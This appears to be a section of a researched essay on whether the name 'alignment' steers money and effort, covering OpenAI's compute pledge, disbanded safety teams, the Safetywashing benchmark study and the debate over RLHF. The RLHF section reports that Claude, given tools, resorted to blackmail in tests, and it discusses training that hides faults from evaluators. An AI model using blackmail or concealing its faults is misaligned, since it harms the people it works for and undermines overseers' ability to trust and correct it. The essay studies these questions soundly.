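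### Could anyone enforce it?

Van Lente and Rip describe a sequence in which other people accept a promise, the promise becomes an agenda, and eventually somebody can demand results. The first two stages happened quickly, as researchers joined the team and published, but it is more doubtful that anybody can demand results.

In July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI's original pledge was narrower, covering only computing power "secured to date" and only work on "superintelligence alignment". OpenAI replied that it was keeping the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company and not just one team.

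The original announcement partly supports that reply, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But it meant contributions to superintelligence alignment, which it had distinguished from the safety of current models. If any "safety efforts" count, OpenAI could include the computing power it uses to make the next ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests, and some of that work is preference fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that OpenAI counted this way. Still, this is the most concrete example of how a loose name could move resources away from the older problem, although the loose name here was "safety", which is even vaguer than "alignment".

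California had more power than the senators because OpenAI needed the state's attorney general not to object when it reorganised its for-profit arm in October 2025. The two sides signed an agreement that a San Francisco court can enforce. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. The company must also report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. The agreement does not reserve any share of computing power or other resources for alignment research, and it uses the word "alignment" only once, in the phrase "mission alignment".

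Some of these terms have had an effect. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the reorganisation, welcomed this in its review of OpenAI's compliance, but found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The campaign also listed eight subjects for OpenAI's first annual report, including the committee's resources, its part in the Hugging Face incident and the effect of a share sale, but not the 20% commitment. By September 2026, even critics who were reading OpenAI's commitments line by line had stopped asking for that commitment to be met, although its four-year period had ten months left.

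Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached trial in the spring of 2026, did not settle the matter either, because the verdict does not show how many chips the Superalignment team received. Musk accused the company of breaching its charitable trust and, according to Miller's *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (2026), of abandoning its safety commitments for profit. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI.

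### The teams that followed

From September 2024 OpenAI again had a team with "alignment" in its name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The team had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026. Anyone who judged the company's research effort by its team names would have counted it as a successor to Superalignment, but its job was not to work out how to control a superintelligence.

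OpenAI also dissolved a team on readiness for artificial general intelligence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had broken up a third group, Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial, admitting it should have sought the company's response before publishing. According to both accounts, senior researchers now handle biological and cyber risks separately. TNW makes a fair case for this arrangement, arguing that people who work beside the engineers may be harder to ignore than a central team that files warnings.

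Researchers' departures are better documented than the loss of teams. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more safety researchers had left OpenAI by August 2024, including cofounder John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Schulman, Wu and Leike had all worked on InstructGPT, so some of the people who gave preference fine-tuning its reputation as alignment research left during this period. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports further departures from the safety and alignment teams, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

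Leike left OpenAI but went on to do similar research at Anthropic, where Claude's automated alignment research is recognisably what OpenAI had planned. OpenAI has also kept publishing alignment research, but it no longer has a dedicated team, and without one outsiders have no way to check how much of the company's effort goes to the older problem.

### Which tests count as progress?

Even researchers outside AI companies often choose to improve whatever a popular benchmark measures. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines how many safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever a company trains a bigger model, the company can present the bigger model as progress on safety.

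They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using twelve tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score is an average, weighted to spread the models out as much as possible (the first principal component). It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking.

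The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them have ranks that differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly reversed ones give −100%. Ren and colleagues arranged every test so that a higher score means a safer model.

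| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Pleasing a language model that stands in for human judges | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Winning votes from members of the public | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
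| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues class two benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, as tests of alignment, since both measure how much people like a model's answers. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment scores behave much like capability scores, and that a laboratory can raise them "without advancing safety". This conclusion fits MT-Bench better than Chatbot Arena, whose correlation is a little below the 67.5% average.

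They also use a term from psychology, the "jangle fallacy", for the mistake of believing that two things differ because they have different names. Their evidence suggests that much of what "alignment" and "capability" benchmarks measure is the same. In the bottom half of the table, more capable models echoed users more and contained more information that could help someone build a weapon. A company that pursued only the tests in the top half could therefore report steady progress while these problems grew.

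*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, which summarised the researchers' results, drew a serious objection from readers. Newer models are usually more capable, but developers have usually also done more safety work on them, so safety could correlate with capability even if capability did nothing for safety by itself. One of the researchers accepted that the correlations don't show cause and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical first step in finding out which problems will persist as models improve.

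InstructGPT suggests a further limit to the results in *Safetywashing*. Raters preferred its smallest version to the full-sized GPT-3, so preference fine-tuning can raise approval without a gain in size. All 26 chat models in the main comparison had already been through fine-tuning of some kind. If it helped every model by a similar amount, it would not affect their order, and the correlation would reflect only the remaining differences between models, which are mostly in capability. The results therefore show that a leaderboard of finished models is a poor measure of alignment work, but they don't show that the work achieved nothing.

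For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models quite differently. Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy, the reverse of the jangle fallacy, when people assume that two things are the same because they share a name. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet BBQ is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model.

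Desai and colleagues left out tests that need human judges, so they have no newer figure for Chatbot Arena. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) extends the question to agents, which act with tools. It compares how rarely models complete harmful tasks with how well they recognise harmless activity, and finds almost no relation across its full set of models. The result was unstable when only a few models were included, which is a reason to be careful with results from the 26 models in *Safetywashing*.

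### Does a label on a paper move money?

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why capability research gets treated as safety research. People assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is about safety. Companies want to look responsible. Researchers describe their work as safety research when they apply to grantmakers who care about safety.

The last of these would be a direct effect of a name on research money. It is plausible, and similar to what British AI specialists told Galanos about exaggerating slightly to win funding. But Ren and colleagues offer it as an explanation and did not examine any grant applications. They also had their own view about where money should go. Most of the work came from the Center for AI Safety, and they end the paper by calling alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research.

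Counting papers that use the word "alignment" would not fill the gap. A hypothetical field might publish 100 papers a year on preference fine-tuning and 20 on dangerous goals, with only the second group using the word. Four years later, both groups have grown fivefold and both use it. A search for "alignment" would then find 600 papers a year, up from 20. Some readers might see this thirtyfold rise as a surge in alignment funding, and others as a takeover by fine-tuning, but dangerous goals would still be the subject of one paper in six, the same share as before.

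Researchers can also repeat the phrase without believing it. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra wrote that all widely deployed language models use RLHF to align their outputs to human values. The paper gives this company description as background, then uses voting theory to argue that RLHF cannot align a model with everybody's values. A reader who stopped after the first few sentences would miss that argument.

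In this case the name seems to have attracted a critic. Economists and voting theorists have studied how to combine people's preferences for decades, and a technique described as "aligning AI with human values" may be a more obvious target for them than one described as "fine-tuning on raters' comparisons". Some of the effort the name has attracted has gone into finding flaws in the technique.

### Was RLHF groundwork or a distraction?

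Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defended research on it in a January 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed to get the simplest method working before they could usefully study harder problems. Most proposals for supervising very capable systems keep the basic structure of RLHF and try to improve the judgements it relies on, for example by having AI systems help the human evaluators. OpenAI's Superalignment programme, announced in July 2023, largely followed this pattern.

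Critics thought the harm from RLHF outweighed its benefits because it made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and the sales attracted investment that brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano accepted that RLHF makes models more useful but thought it had only a small effect on the overall pace of AI development. He argued that imitating well-written answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it.

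Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had just set off a rush of spending, and Habryka doubted that OpenAI could have made it so well behaved by imitation alone. Christiano replied that people were responding mainly to a free chatbot that anyone could use, and that the gain from RLHF itself was modest.

The evidence from 2022 partly supports both positions. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of models trained with RLHF to those of models trained only on demonstrations. But RLHF was also cheap, so other companies would probably have adopted it before long. Nobody knows how many people would have signed up for a ChatGPT trained only on demonstrations.

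Critics also charge that RLHF hides the harder problem. A model trained to give answers people like will stop showing faults that would have worried them, whether or not the training has removed the causes. Anthropic's experience gives this some support, since its chat-based training seemed sufficient until Claude, given tools, resorted to blackmail in tests. But the company found the problem by testing capable models that already followed instructions, the kind of study Christiano hoped RLHF would make possible.

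Both sides mostly argue about the technique, and would disagree in much the same way if it had a different name. But Christiano warned against treating every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment, and thought such research counted as alignment work only if it addressed a real alignment problem. If a grantmaker funds a slightly better chatbot as alignment work, the label is partly to blame. Neither side has produced more than a very little evidence about grants, so it is unclear how often this happens.

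### What public money buys

The UK AI Security Institute runs one of the few large public funds with "alignment" in its name. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The money comes from British and Canadian public bodies, philanthropists, and companies including Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries.

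AISI's definition of alignment is broad enough to include preference fine-tuning, but its call for proposals was mostly about the older problem of how people could trust systems that might deceive them or whose work they cannot check. Post-training methods were one subject on a long list, and AISI invited applications from fields as different as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science.

The companies that call the training of their products "alignment" have also paid into a fund where the word means a problem they have not solved. This counts against the idea that the commercial meaning has replaced the old one. But the sums are small. The £27 million fund is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate of OpenAI's gift. Anthropic's revenue averaged roughly $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the company took in the value of the fund about every ten hours.

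The money also can't be attributed to the name. The British government might well have funded the same projects under another title, as the EU might have with its billions for personalised medicine. AISI was studying dangerous AI before it had an Alignment Project, and "AI control" or "AI security" would have described much of the research just as well.

### Money without the name

The simplest explanation for the growth of preference fine-tuning is that the training was cheap and produced results that customers liked and paid for. A company that had never heard of the alignment problem would still have had good reason to copy the method.

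Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, another part of post-training, provides a rough test of this explanation. It became a major use of computing power from 2024, and companies mostly sold the results as "reasoning". It didn't need the name "alignment" to get funded, because the models became visibly better at work that customers pay for.

Superalignment, by contrast, had the name, a famous leader, a public pledge and a stated link to human survival, but by most accounts it couldn't get the chips. The two cases aren't a controlled experiment, since reasoning and superintelligence differ in far more than name. Together, though, they suggest that inside a company, the prospect of a better product influences computing budgets much more than the name does.

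The name probably matters more where there is no product to sell. A doctoral student choosing a subject, or a foundation that wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe, has less to go on than a company with sales figures, and may rely more on what the work is called. A foundation could cheaply test whether the name sways its reviewers by sending half of them a proposal to improve "alignment with human values" and the other half the same proposal with that phrase changed to "fine-tuning on raters' preferences".
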